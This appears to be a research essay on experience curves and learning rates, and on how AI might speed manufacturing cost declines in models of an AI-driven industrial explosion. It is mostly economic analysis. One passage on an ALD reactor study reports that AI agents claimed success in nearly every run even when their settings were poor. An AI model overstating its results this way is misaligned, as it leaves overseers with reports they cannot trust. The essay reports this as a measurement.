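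Many of the models also used Wright's law, but their builders added limits on growth and cost floors, and actual solar costs repeatedly fell below those floors. A 2010 forecast that used Wright's law without these constraints came much closer to actual 2020 solar costs than any of the models did. This is stronger evidence than a hindcast because the forecasters couldn't have known the result, but it is only a single forecast, for a very successful product.

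Way and colleagues forecast that solar electricity would cost about $2–40 per megawatt-hour in 2050 (a 95% range) if the world replaces fossil fuels quickly. The range for electrolysers was much wider because their price record is short and erratic.

It is too early to judge forecasts for 2050, but prices since 2019 allow a rough check of the method. Starting from the average module price in 2019 and using the actual growth in capacity, the solar formula gives a 95% range of $0.11–0.52 a watt for the end of 2024. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, yet the Chinese export price of about $0.10 was still just below it. Part of the miss comes from comparing a world average with Chinese prices.

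Batteries have stayed closer to their curve. The 2026 price rise is not enough to reject the forecast, because the method allows for years when costs go up.

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, report that renewable costs have typically stayed within the method's 95% ranges. They cite earlier work by Way and colleagues for this rather than testing it again. J. Doyne Farmer also co-wrote the studies by Nagy, Lafond, Way and their colleagues, and Way co-wrote the comparison with experts. The method would be easier to trust if an unrelated group had tested it on different products.

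### Products that never got cheap

Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of "the vast majority" of technologies have stayed roughly constant, while a select group has improved quickly for decades. Tests of experience curves draw mainly on technologies that have improved. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published experience curves and started from a list of technologies that had improved significantly. They warn that their sample is probably strongly biased.

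Even without such a choice, products with long records tend to be successful ones. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of cost and production data without a gap, and a product that remains expensive may not stay on the market that long. Suppose half of new products have a learning rate of 20% and the other half have a rate of zero. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second stay on the market long enough to be included, the average learning rate in the data is 16%, compared with 10% for all the products.

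Hindcasting doesn't solve this problem. Even if each forecast uses only data from a product's early years, the test still relies on hindsight because it includes only products that survived.

Survivorship bias matters less for solar panels, batteries and chips, which are known survivors, than for humanoid robots, which have only a few years of sales. A forecaster who gives humanoids a 20% learning rate because solar panels had one is assuming that humanoids will survive too.

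Experts may be more useful for predicting the cost of a new product if they judge its design instead of estimating the cost themselves. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex each part is and how much customisation it needs. The researchers then look up the learning rates of older technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. That is encouraging, although a wide enough range would overlap with actual costs even if the method were poor.

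### From ten doublings to thirty

Small errors in a learning rate compound with each doubling. The table shows what happens to a machine that costs $10,000 today.

| Further doublings | Cost at 15% | Cost at 25% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4,437 | $2,373 | 1.9 |
| 10 | $1,969 | $563 | 3.5 |
| 20 | $388 | $32 | 12 |
| 30 | $76 | $1.79 | 43 |

If the cost of a machine fell by 25% instead of 15% with each doubling of cumulative production, a buyer with a fixed budget could afford 0.85/0.75, or 1.13, times as many machines after one doubling. This advantage would compound to 3.5 times as many after ten doublings and 43 times as many after thirty.

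A gap of ten percentage points in the learning rate is well within the uncertainty for real products. Even with 41 years of solar prices, Lafond and colleagues' numbers imply a 95% range of roughly 15–30%.

Thirty doublings also means making about a billion times as many units as before. For humanoids, of which roughly 20,000 had been made by the end of 2025, that would be more than 2,500 robots for every person alive. Few products have records that cover even 22 doublings, as those for solar panels do. A forecast of thirty doublings for a robot therefore goes beyond both the evidence and any plausible market for one design.

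### Growth many times faster

Nagy and colleagues point out that production grew fairly steadily in these tests, so the tests can't show whether Wright's law or Moore's law would forecast better in a sudden boom.

Solar modules show how large the difference could be. Suppose a module costs $1.00 and cumulative production, which had doubled every 2.2 years, doubles every six months for the next five years.

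| Assumption | Cost after five years |
|---|---|
| Experience caused all of the past decline | $0.07 |
| Experience caused half of it | $0.20 |
| Time caused all of it | $0.55 |

The 95% range around the first forecast is about $0.02–0.28. It excludes the $0.55 forecast from Moore's law, even though Moore's law did nearly as well as Wright's law in the tests. The range accounts for random shocks and uncertainty in the exponent, but it is calculated on the assumption that experience causes the fall in cost.

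The formula also makes a rushed expansion look more predictable than a slow one. At the old growth rate, ten doublings of solar production would take about 22 years, and the 95% range would be a factor of 7 either way. If they took five years, the range would shrink to a factor of 4, because the formula adds one shock per year. But a boom could bring larger shocks, such as shortages of parts and price wars between new factories.

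Experience curves are especially risky to extrapolate for products whose production grows slowly. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the cost of milk fell by 2% a year while estimated cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year. Dividing one by the other gives an exponent of 2.6, or a learning rate of 83%. This does no harm as long as production keeps growing slowly. But if cumulative production began to double every year, the curve would predict that milk gets 83% cheaper each year.

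The two laws' forecasts would also differ if production growth slowed suddenly. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind power kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Their central forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is $8 per megawatt-hour if costs keep falling with time, but $12–15 if costs fall with cumulative production.

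### Choosing the data and the range

The choice of years can determine the forecast, so a forecaster should fit the curve to several periods and report how much the forecast changes. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launches, predicts that the cost of reaching orbit will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram to $300 by 2040. It assumes that launched payload keeps growing at 13.3% a year, its average since 2010, when the curve seems to have become steeper. At that rate, cumulative payload would double fewer than three times by 2040, so the forecast implies a learning rate of around 60%. A forecaster who relies on such a steep rate needs a reason to think that whatever changed in 2010 will keep lowering costs.

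A forecast should also cover no more years or doublings than the data it is based on. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the exponent adds more to the error than future shocks do. With only three years of data, and shocks no larger than solar's, the 95% range for a forecast ten years ahead would extend a factor of 13 above and below the central estimate, compared with 3.2 for solar itself. The true range would be even wider, because three years are too few to measure the size of the shocks.

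An experience-curve forecast needs a current starting cost. About 85% of the solar cost projections in recent energy models were above Baumgärtner and Farmer's central forecast. Most of the gap disappeared when they corrected the models' outdated starting costs, so the models' assumptions about progress were no longer the main problem.

A forecast should give its error range as a factor by which the cost could be higher or lower, rather than as a fixed number of dollars. A forecast for a production boom should also compare the Wright's law case, in which cost falls with cumulative production, with a case in which cost falls only with time. A buyer who can afford the product only in the Wright's law case is relying on the assumption that production causes the cost to fall.

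### Forecasting the parts separately

Forecasting each part of a technology's cost separately can reveal a slowdown that is hard to see in the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building solar and wind farms into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. Both costs have fallen by about 12% a year for solar since 1990. For wind, turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs have not fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install.

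They therefore expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and to level off near $35, about five times their forecast for solar in 2050. A single curve fitted to wind's total cost would keep falling. Splitting the cost into parts makes little difference for solar, because those parts have fallen at similar rates.

Splitting a product into too many parts can cause overfitting. Each part needs its own exponent, and a model with many exponents can match past costs closely by fitting chance fluctuations. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) list overfitting among the common causes of unreliable energy forecasts, along with selective data and arbitrary assumptions. A robot forecast might reasonably use separate curves for reducers, computers and batteries, which depend on different markets,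 but a separate curve for each joint would add little.

Which units count as experience for a part can change which product is forecast to end up cheaper. In Atouife and Jenkins' forecasts for electrolysers, PEM stacks stay more expensive than Western-made alkaline ones if all types share one experience curve, but eventually become cheaper if each type's costs fall only with its own production. They recommend running several such versions, since we can't yet tell from the data which is right.

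## Could AI make learning faster than it has been?

AI could make costs fall faster by learning more from each unit made, which would lower the whole cost curve once, or by raising the learning rate, which would save more with every doubling of production. Experiments in chipmaking offer some support for a one-time gain, but nobody has yet measured a lasting rise in the learning rate.

### A lower curve or a steeper one

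Suppose AI learns k times as much from each unit as human engineers do. A factory that has made x units then has as much useful experience as the engineers would have after k·x units, and Wright's law becomes

c = a·(k·x)^(−b) = k^(−b) × a·x^(−b)

The factor k^(−b) does not depend on x. If k is 10 and the learning rate is 20%, the factor is 10^(−0.322), or 0.48, so every unit costs 52% less than it otherwise would. This is the same saving as 3.3 ordinary doublings would give, since 2^3.3 is about 10. The slope doesn't change, so each further doubling still lowers the cost by 20%. At a 10% learning rate, the same tenfold gain would cut the cost by only 30%.

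The whole saving comes at once only if AI can also learn ten times as much from the factory's old records. If it can learn more from new units but not from old records, the saving builds up over the next few doublings. The table shows this second case for a product that costs $100 today, alongside a rise in the learning rate from 20% to 30%.

| Further doublings | 20% learning rate | 20%, but ten times as much learned from each new unit | 30% learning rate |
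|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $80 | $46 | $70 |
| 2 | $64 | $33 | $49 |
| 5 | $33 | $16 | $17 |
| 10 | $10.70 | $5.10 | $2.80 |
| 20 | $1.15 | $0.55 | $0.08 |

For the first five doublings, the one-off gain is worth more, and a mature industry may never double its cumulative output more than five times. A steeper curve would eventually matter much more for a young product such as the humanoid robot, whose cumulative output could double many more times.

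### Davidson's case for a one-off gain

Tom Davidson defended the one-off view in an online discussion of an essay he wrote with Rose Hadshar on the industrial explosion. A reader had suggested that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would need fewer doublings to halve a cost because it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience. Davidson replied that if it learned ten times as much per robot, it would get as far with 10 billion robots as humans would with 100 billion, and that costs would then fall by the same percentage per doubling as before.

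Davidson's main objection to a permanently steeper curve was that AI's advantage would have to keep growing, and he asked why it should. With a learning rate of 30% instead of 20%, AI would have to get an average of 63 times as much out of each unit as engineers do over ten doublings, and about 4,000 times as much over twenty.

The reader answered that large ratios are common when someone gets a design right on the first try. A modern engineer can calculate how strong a rope bridge needs to be, whereas an ancient culture might have needed a thousand failed bridges to find out. He also asked what would happen if ten-year-olds ran a robot company. On the one-off view, they would eventually reach the same price after building ten times as many robots. That seemed implausible, and Davidson agreed that the children might never build a working robot.

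This led them to an intermediate idea, in which humans and AI follow the same curve but humans reach a plateau sooner. A lower plateau can look like a higher learning rate. The $50,000 robot with a $10,000 cost floor in the earlier example cost $14,300 after ten doublings. If AI reduced the floor to $2,000, the robot would cost about $7,200 after the same ten doublings. An analyst who fitted a plain Wright's law curve to the start and end points would report that the learning rate had risen from 12% to 18%.

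Davidson also conceded that AI might find better ways of organising research, as humans did when they developed the scientific method. This could produce one enormous gain, or a series of smaller gains that looks like a steeper curve.

In McNerney and colleagues' model of trial and error, more attempts per unit lower the curve without changing its slope, which supports Davidson's view. But the designers in that model try changes at random. An AI that could predict which changes would work, or redesign a product so that its parts affected each other less, might change the slope too.

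### Engineers against algorithms

The best-known measurement of what algorithms add to process development comes from Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) gave engineers and algorithms the same task of finding settings for a machine that uses plasma, an electrically charged gas, to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. Each "recipe" set eleven values, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and the hole had to meet six targets.

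The players used a simulator that Lam had adjusted to match real etching data, because a contest on real wafers would have been expensive and hard to interpret. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting all the targets.

The best of three senior engineers succeeded for $105,000, which paid for 84 recipes in 21 batches. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next recipe. They started without any information about plasma, and only 13 of their 300 runs cost less than the best engineer's $105,000. One run that the researchers allowed to continue cost $739,000.

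The cheapest method was to let the engineer start and an algorithm finish. The engineer handed over the results so far and a narrower range of settings to search. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median cost was $52,000. The algorithm still wasted recipes if it took over too early. People made quick progress at first but struggled to meet all six targets at once, so a late handover meant paying for trials that helped little.

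Halving the cost of development roughly doubles the number of experiments a budget can buy. If experiments were all that lowered a product's cost, this would be a one-off gain with k = 2, equivalent to one doubling of production. The real effect on chip costs is probably smaller, because the contest covered one simulated step out of hundreds and measured the cost of developing a process, not the cost of running it.

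### AI that starts with some knowledge

Language models are trained on text about chemistry and physics, so they might also be able to take over the engineer's opening role. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models on ALD process* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. The agents controlled a simulated reactor that builds a thin film by alternating two gases, and had to decide how long each gas should flow. The agents reported success in all but one of 200 runs, after an average of 5 to 26 trials depending on the task.

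Not all of those successes produced good settings. When GPT-5 had to tune a slow process and started from gas pulses that were much too short, its final settings gave on average only 86% of the possible growth per cycle. It reached 99% when it started from longer pulses.

*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a task closer to daily work in a fab. Light distorts the patterns it prints on a chip, so engineers compensate by changing the shapes on the mask, using recipes that can contain thousands of special rules. The agent had ten trials on each of 20 small layouts, using commercial simulation software. It cut the average worst error in the position of a printed edge from 20.2 to 10.5 nanometres. Bayesian optimisation reached only 19.8, partly because it was limited to tuning settings chosen in advance, while the agent could also write new rules.

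The agent kept notes on what it learned from each trial. Without those notes or its earlier results, its average worst error was 12.1 nanometres, so accumulated experience helped, but less than the knowledge and tools the agent started with. Most of the progress on one of the two chip layers came immediately, with the median worst error falling to 8.4 nanometres after one trial and 5.2 after ten. In a separate run with a different model, 100 trials on one layout from that layer reduced the error to 4.5 nanometres. A fast start followed by slower progress is closer to a one-off gain than to a steeper learning curve.

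*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that met Lam's etching targets in five trials, while the best engineer needed 84. The two numbers don't measure the same task, because the researchers ran their own simulation on artificially generated data, and the five trials leave out the method's earlier training on an emulator, a fast imitation of the machine.

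All four studies used simulations, which are useful only insofar as they match real machines. Accurate simulations can also be slow, and some detailed etching simulations take from several hours to days each, according to *EPreNet*, a paper on faster substitutes. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* describes an approach in which simulations narrow down the options and physical wafers increasingly serve to check them.

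If simulation replaced most physical trials, progress would depend more on computing power than on cumulative production. Costs could then fall quickly even in a factory with flat output, a pattern Wright's law doesn't describe.

### Chip design and factory control

Software companies report much larger gains in chip design. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) collects several of their claims, including Cadence's tenfold improvement in some design and checking tasks and Synopsys' 50-fold speed-up in producing a checked description of a circuit. The companies chose both the tasks and the baselines, and none of the numbers measures how long it takes to deliver a finished chip.

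Speeding up one stage has a limited effect on the whole. If a stage takes a share f of a project and becomes s times faster, the project becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times faster. In Wang's illustration, writing the design takes 20% of the time and AI does it 20 times faster, which makes the whole project only 1.23 times faster. Even if the stage took no time at all, the result would be 1.25.

Making fewer mistakes in chip designs might save more time than writing the designs faster. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects worked on the first attempt. Fixing a serious fault in a finished chip can require another round of manufacturing, which takes months.

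In factory control, the measured gains are small. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports on AI trained to decide which wafers each machine should process next. In a simulation built from data from a real fab with more than 1,000 machines, the AI raised output by up to 1% and reduced lateness by up to 4%. The gains were larger on simpler public test models. Experts had already tuned the real fab's dispatching rules well, which left less to improve.

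If all of a fab's costs were fixed, 1% more output would lower the cost of a wafer by about 1%. At a 20% learning rate, a fab would get the same saving from a 3% increase in cumulative production.

AI could also raise yields sooner by finding the causes of defects, though only until few defects are left. Wang describes a study at the chip maker NXP that proposed dropping 42–74% of the test items for some chips. But running fewer tests can let faulty chips through, and can also remove data that engineers need to improve the yield.

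### What stays slow

Physical processes limit how often anyone can learn, however intelligent they are. Wang cites a 2021 industry figure of about 12 weeks to process a wafer, or 14–20 weeks for advanced chips. Suppose a round of learning takes 16 weeks of processing and two weeks of analysis. If AI cuts the analysis to one day, the round shrinks from 18 weeks to about 16, and a fab completes 16 rounds in five years instead of 14. Engineers can avoid some of the wait by testing single steps or running many variants side by side. AI therefore helps more by choosing better experiments than by analysing results faster.

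Durability tests are hard to shorten. A robot joint that should run continuously for three years takes three years to test under normal conditions. Running a hundred joints for eleven days gives the same total hours but can't reveal wear that appears only in the second year. Engineers can overload a joint to make it fail sooner, but they have to show that it fails the same way it would in normal use.

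Moulds, cutting tools and special machines take weeks or months to make, and a new fab takes longer to build. AI can improve the plans and reduce rework, but it can't remove the building time.

These delays matter more when production grows quickly. If an improvement takes six months to test and introduce, today's cost reflects the experience of six months ago. When cumulative production doubles every two years, the factory is a quarter of a doubling behind and, at a 20% learning rate, its cost is 6% higher than without the delay. When cumulative production doubles every six months, the factory is a full doubling behind and its cost is 25% higher. Cutting the delay to three months would reduce that extra cost to 12%, which is another one-off gain.

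### How to recognise a steeper curve

The clearest test would compare factories that use AI with factories that make the same product without it, over several doublings of their own production. Researchers would need manufacturing costs rather than prices, with wages, input prices and product quality held constant. They would also need factories that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to how well they were run, since good managers might adopt AI early and also cut costs faster.

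The gap between the two groups would show which kind of gain AI had produced. In the example at the start of this section, if AI learns ten times as much from each new unit, its factory's costs fall to 58% of the other factory's after one doubling and 48% after five, then stay there. If AI instead raises the learning rate to 30%, its factory's costs are 88% of the other's after one doubling, 51% after five and 26% after ten, and the percentage keeps falling.

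A widening gap over the first two doublings would therefore do little to distinguish the two kinds of gain, because both produce one. Random fluctuations in cost also make the test harder. If costs varied as much from year to year as solar module prices have, and production doubled once a year, it would take at least five years to distinguish a 30% learning rate from a 20% one with 95% confidence.

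Researchers should also record how many experiments each factory ran, both physical and simulated, and how much each one improved yield or cost. Otherwise they could mistake a larger research budget for better learning. At recent growth rates, five doublings would take about two and a half years for humanoid robots and about forty years for industrial arms.

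## What learning rates do models of an industrial explosion assume?

The best-known forecast of an accelerating industrial explosion assumes that costs fall by 13–50% each time the number of robots doubles. Most other models have no learning rate for robots or factories. Some hold technology fixed, and others make progress depend on research spending instead of production. A learning rate shortens each successive doubling of the robot economy, which would otherwise grow fast but at a constant rate.

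### Davidson and Hadshar's forecast

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, starts with AI that can do any cognitive work. The AI first directs human workers, which produces a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. Robots then take over the physical work, including making more robots.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the robots would take to double in number, using today's physical technology:

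- American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the essay misprints both as billions). If all that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut the time to between a half and a quarter of that.
- A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and as well as the best people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Having to build new factories quickly stretches this to one or two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one.

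The paper gives the second estimate less weight and settles on roughly a year, but the appendix containing these calculations concludes that "a few years" is likely. The starting point is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three.

If a robot takes half as much work and equipment to make, the existing robots can make twice as many in a year, and the growth rate doubles. A price cut that only reduces the seller's profit doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't free any machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

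Finally, they ask how far the expansion could go. Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10^17 watts to the Earth. If 5% of it powered robots that use 100 watts each, like a human body, there could be 10^14 of them, or more than 10,000 per person. Factories had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when they wrote, so production could grow by nine orders of magnitude, which is about 30 doublings. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the final doubling times are as follows:

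| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Learning rate | Doubling time after a billionfold expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 6 days |
| 3 | 21% | 9 hours |
| 1 | 50% | 0.03 seconds |

Davidson and Hadshar don't take the last row literally. They look to biology for a limit on the speed of growth, note that fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, and conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

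Their main caveat is that the calculation covers only robots. Factories, machines and infrastructure may have slower learning rates and could hold back the expansion. Cumulative production of this capital also has fewer doublings ahead, because the world has already made so much steel, machinery and concrete. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If cumulative production of this capital grew by about as much, it would double 10–13 times, not 30. With three doublings needed to halve the cost, the doubling time would then fall to 17–37 days instead of nine hours.

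### The evidence for one to five doublings

Davidson and Hadshar had no robot learning rate they trusted, so they collected figures from other sectors. The third column converts those figures into learning rates.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Equivalent learning rate | What doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | Cumulative production |
| Computer hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | Cumulative production |
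| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | Cumulative production |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | Cumulative production |
| Robots (ARK) | 1 | 50% | Cumulative production |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Research effort |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% | Research effort |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% | Research effort |

The first four rows come from Nagy and colleagues. The range of one to five doublings leaves out the slower half of the rows for chemicals, energy and agriculture, and the essay doesn't explain why robots should do better than those products. ARK's 50% is weak support for the fast end of the range because it may be based on a single doubling of sales.

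The last three rows come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, and they measure something different. Bloom and colleagues studied how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. Their equation is

growth rate of A = α·A^(−β)·S

where A is the level of technology, S is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β (beta) says how quickly further progress gets harder. For A to keep growing at a steady rate, S has to grow β times as fast as A does.

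For Moore's law, A is the density of transistors on a chip. The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates that density grew by 35% a year while progress per researcher fell by 7% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives β = 0.2, so each doubling of density took 0.2 doublings of research effort, or about 15% more researchers. The calculation uses neither the cost of a chip nor the number of chips ever made, so the 97% in the table is not a learning rate in the sense of Wright's law and doesn't conflict with the 20% that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips.

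Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge part of this in a footnote. They describe the quantity as cumulative research spending and assume that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does, because twice as many robots provide twice as much data and twice as many chances to experiment. This assumption is reasonable if research depends on physical trials, but research could grow faster than the robot population if AI can do most of it in software. If research doubled twice for every doubling of robots, a technology with β = 3 would halve in cost after 1.5 doublings of robots, which is a learning rate of 37%. If research grew only half as fast as the robots, the learning rate would be 11%.

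Mixing up the two quantities introduces only limited error into the forecast. Davidson and Hadshar exclude Moore's law from their range as an outlier. Their middle value of three doublings matches the economy-wide figure, which is about research, but it also corresponds to a learning rate of 21%, which is ordinary for manufactured products.

### Why a small change in the rate matters

Suppose that the first doubling of the robot population takes a time T and that each doubling lowers costs by the learning rate L.

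1. The second doubling takes T·(1 − L), the third takes T·(1 − L)², and so on.
2. The total is S = T + T·(1 − L) + T·(1 − L)² + …
3. Multiplying by (1 − L) removes the first term, so (1 − L)·S = S − T.
4. Solving for S gives S = T/L.

The total time for all the doublings, including the first, is T/L. If T is one year, the total is 2 years at a learning rate of 50%, 5 years at 20% and 7.7 years at 13%. The table also shows how long the first ten and the first thirty doublings take. Ten doublings are a thousandfold expansion.

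| Learning rate | First 10 doublings | First 30 doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 21% | 4.4 years | 4.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 13% | 5.8 years | 7.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 7% | 7.5 years | 13.1 years | 14.9 years |
| 0% | 10 years | 30 years | No limit |

An endless series of doublings can't actually happen in five years, so the last column only shows how soon growth would reach some other limit. The learning rate also matters less at the beginning. A thousandfold expansion takes 5.8 years at a 13% learning rate and 10 years with no learning, which is less than twice as long. The gap becomes large only after many more doublings, when the learning rate is also least reliable.

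The total is proportional to T, so an error in the length of the first doubling matters just as much. If the first doubling takes three years, one possible reading of "a few years", the total at a 20% learning rate is 15 years.

### Floors, slow parts and delays

A floor on the doubling time eventually ends the acceleration. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year, a fifth of that time never shrinks, and the rest falls by 20% with each doubling. Thirty doublings then take 10 years, compared with 5 without the floor. By the end, each doubling takes about 2.4 months however many more robots the factories make, so growth is exponential at a steady rate.

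Products with low learning rates have a similar effect. If the initial doubling time is one year, and half of it depends on products with a 20% learning rate and half on products with a 5% rate, all the doublings take a total of 0.5/0.20 + 0.5/0.05 = 12.5 years. The slow half accounts for 10 of those years. Even 5% may be too high for some of what a robot economy needs, since minerals have barely become cheaper over the long run and construction has often become more expensive.

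Energy could also limit how quickly factories double. A reader of the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that it may greatly underestimate the shortest possible doubling time of a self-replicating factory that runs on solar panels, because the panels have to generate enough energy to make the next set. If a panel takes six months to generate as much energy as it took to make, the system can't double in less than about four months, even if it spends all its energy on making more panels.

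Delays are a less obvious limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), by Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, includes a simple model in which new equipment starts working only after a fixed delay τ. If equipment would reproduce itself at a rate a without the delay, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a·e^(−gτ)

If the delay is short compared with the doubling time, g is close to a, but if it is long, cheaper equipment does little to speed up growth. The table applies the formula to an economy that would double in a year without delay, first with its original equipment costs and then with cheaper equipment. The three-month delay is at the top of the range Binder considers realistic for buildings that robots put up quickly.

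| Cost of equipment | Doubling time without the delay | Doubling time with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 months | 14 months |
| 1/10 | 37 days | 80 days |
| 1/100 | 4 days | 30 days |
| 1/1,000 | 9 hours | 17 days |

If costs halve every three doublings, Davidson and Hadshar's billionfold expansion cuts them to a thousandth. If construction delays stayed at three months, the robots would double in 17 days, which is still extremely fast but about 45 times as long as nine hours. For doublings to take only hours, the delays have to shrink along with the costs, and an experience curve for costs doesn't show whether they would.

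### Davidson's 2023 model and GATE

Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was an earlier attempt to simulate how cheaper and more plentiful computing power would automate the economy. Its hardware parameter describes the returns to research. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), Davidson used data on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022 to estimate that each doubling of research input produces about 5.2 doublings of computing performance per dollar, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. That is a 37-fold increase in the central case and a 20-fold to 140-fold increase across the range.

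The figure of 5.2 has the same meaning as Bloom and colleagues' figure for Moore's law, though it looks very large next to a learning rate of 20%. If one doubling of research yields 5.2 doublings of performance, then one doubling of performance takes 1/5.2, or 0.19, doublings of research.

GATE, a model of how AI automation would affect growth, also makes hardware depend on research. With H for the computing performance a dollar buys and I for yearly spending on hardware research,

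growth rate of H = θ·H^(−φ)·I^λ

where θ (theta) is set to match recent progress of 27.5% a year. The exponent λ (lambda) says how much extra spending speeds up progress, and φ (phi) says how quickly progress gets harder. Epoch AI's default for λ is 0.14. It comes from a value of 0.4 for the work of researchers on Stockfish, a chess program, multiplied by 0.35 because extra money doesn't buy an equal increase in research work. The default for φ is 0.4 divided by Davidson's 5.2, or 0.0769.

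Because λ refers to money and Davidson's 5.2 to research work, a doubling of research spending in GATE eventually leads to only 0.14/0.0769 = 1.8 doublings of performance per dollar. Users can set φ anywhere from 0.01 to 1. The equation gives the following improvements in performance per dollar after ten years:

| φ | Research spending stays the same | Research spending rises tenfold at the start |
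|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15 times | 42 times |
| 0.0769 (default) | 12 times | 28 times |
| 1 | 3.8 times | 4.8 times |

These figures ignore Epoch AI's ceiling on hardware performance per dollar, which by default is 100,000 times the initial level. Growth slows gradually as hardware approaches the ceiling, so including it would somewhat lower the larger figures.

Cumulative production doesn't appear in the equation. If chip makers doubled their output while research spending stayed the same, chip designs would improve no faster. Expanding quickly would also raise the cost of computing, because GATE includes a penalty for it. With the default settings, each unit costs 1.3 times the normal price if the world's computing capacity grows by 10% in a year, and ten times the normal price if capacity doubles. Across the range of steepness that Epoch AI considers for this penalty, the multiple for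 doubling varies from about 4 to 24. A surge in orders, which makes chips cheaper under Wright's law, makes them more expensive in GATE until the extra output funds more research.

GATE has no learning rate for robots or factories. It leaves out technical progress outside AI, so ordinary machines and buildings never become cheaper to make. Output can still grow very fast as AI takes over more work.

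### Binder's economy with fixed technology

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year without any technical progress. He uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He combines these with data on each industry's equipment to calculate how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. If it reinvested only half, it would take about 20 months to double.

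*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* sets the learning rate to zero. The automated sector in the model settles into a constant growth rate, and extra investment from the rest of the economy makes the sector larger at the start but doesn't speed up its long-run growth. Ten doublings take ten years, compared with 4.4 years at a 21% learning rate. Binder considers fixed technology a conservative assumption that would fail within a few doublings, once AI had invented better methods.

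His results also suggest that once robots cost about $30,000, a high learning rate for robots alone would do little to speed up growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* assumes that price for a robot body. If robots cost ten times as much, and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the economy would still double in just over two years with factories as busy as they are today. Free labour would raise the growth rate only slightly above the central case. The costs of machinery, metals, power stations and buildings matter more, because these make up most of what a self-copying economy has to produce.

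Readers of Part 1 debated whether chips belong on that list. One thought chip production could become the bottleneck after perhaps four doublings, because it is complex and has long lead times. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, but he had not looked into it in detail.

In Part 3, Binder estimates how much faster the economy could grow if it used better methods that already exist. For example, a factory without people needs no offices, and an economy that doubles every year has little use for machines built to last 30 years. The central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. In the formula T/L, using these methods shortens T and leaves L at zero.

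Binder uses some methods that are decades old because the American economy could once have copied itself faster if labour had been free. He calculates that this rate has more than halved since 1947. Manufacturers became more productive mainly by replacing workers with machines, so each unit of output now takes less labour but more equipment. On an experience curve, the saving in wages appears as a fall in cost. When robots do the work, saving labour is worth much less, and extra equipment slows the economy's growth. The usual 20% learning rate could therefore overstate how much each doubling would shorten the next. Engineers in an automated economy would have good reason to save equipment instead, but no past industry shows how quickly they could do it.

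### Scenarios and production forecasts

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends, rather than predicts, a course of events in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The economy still roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). We can't infer a learning rate from this pace, because steady annual doubling could mean that costs aren't falling, or that they are falling while governments hold back the expansion.

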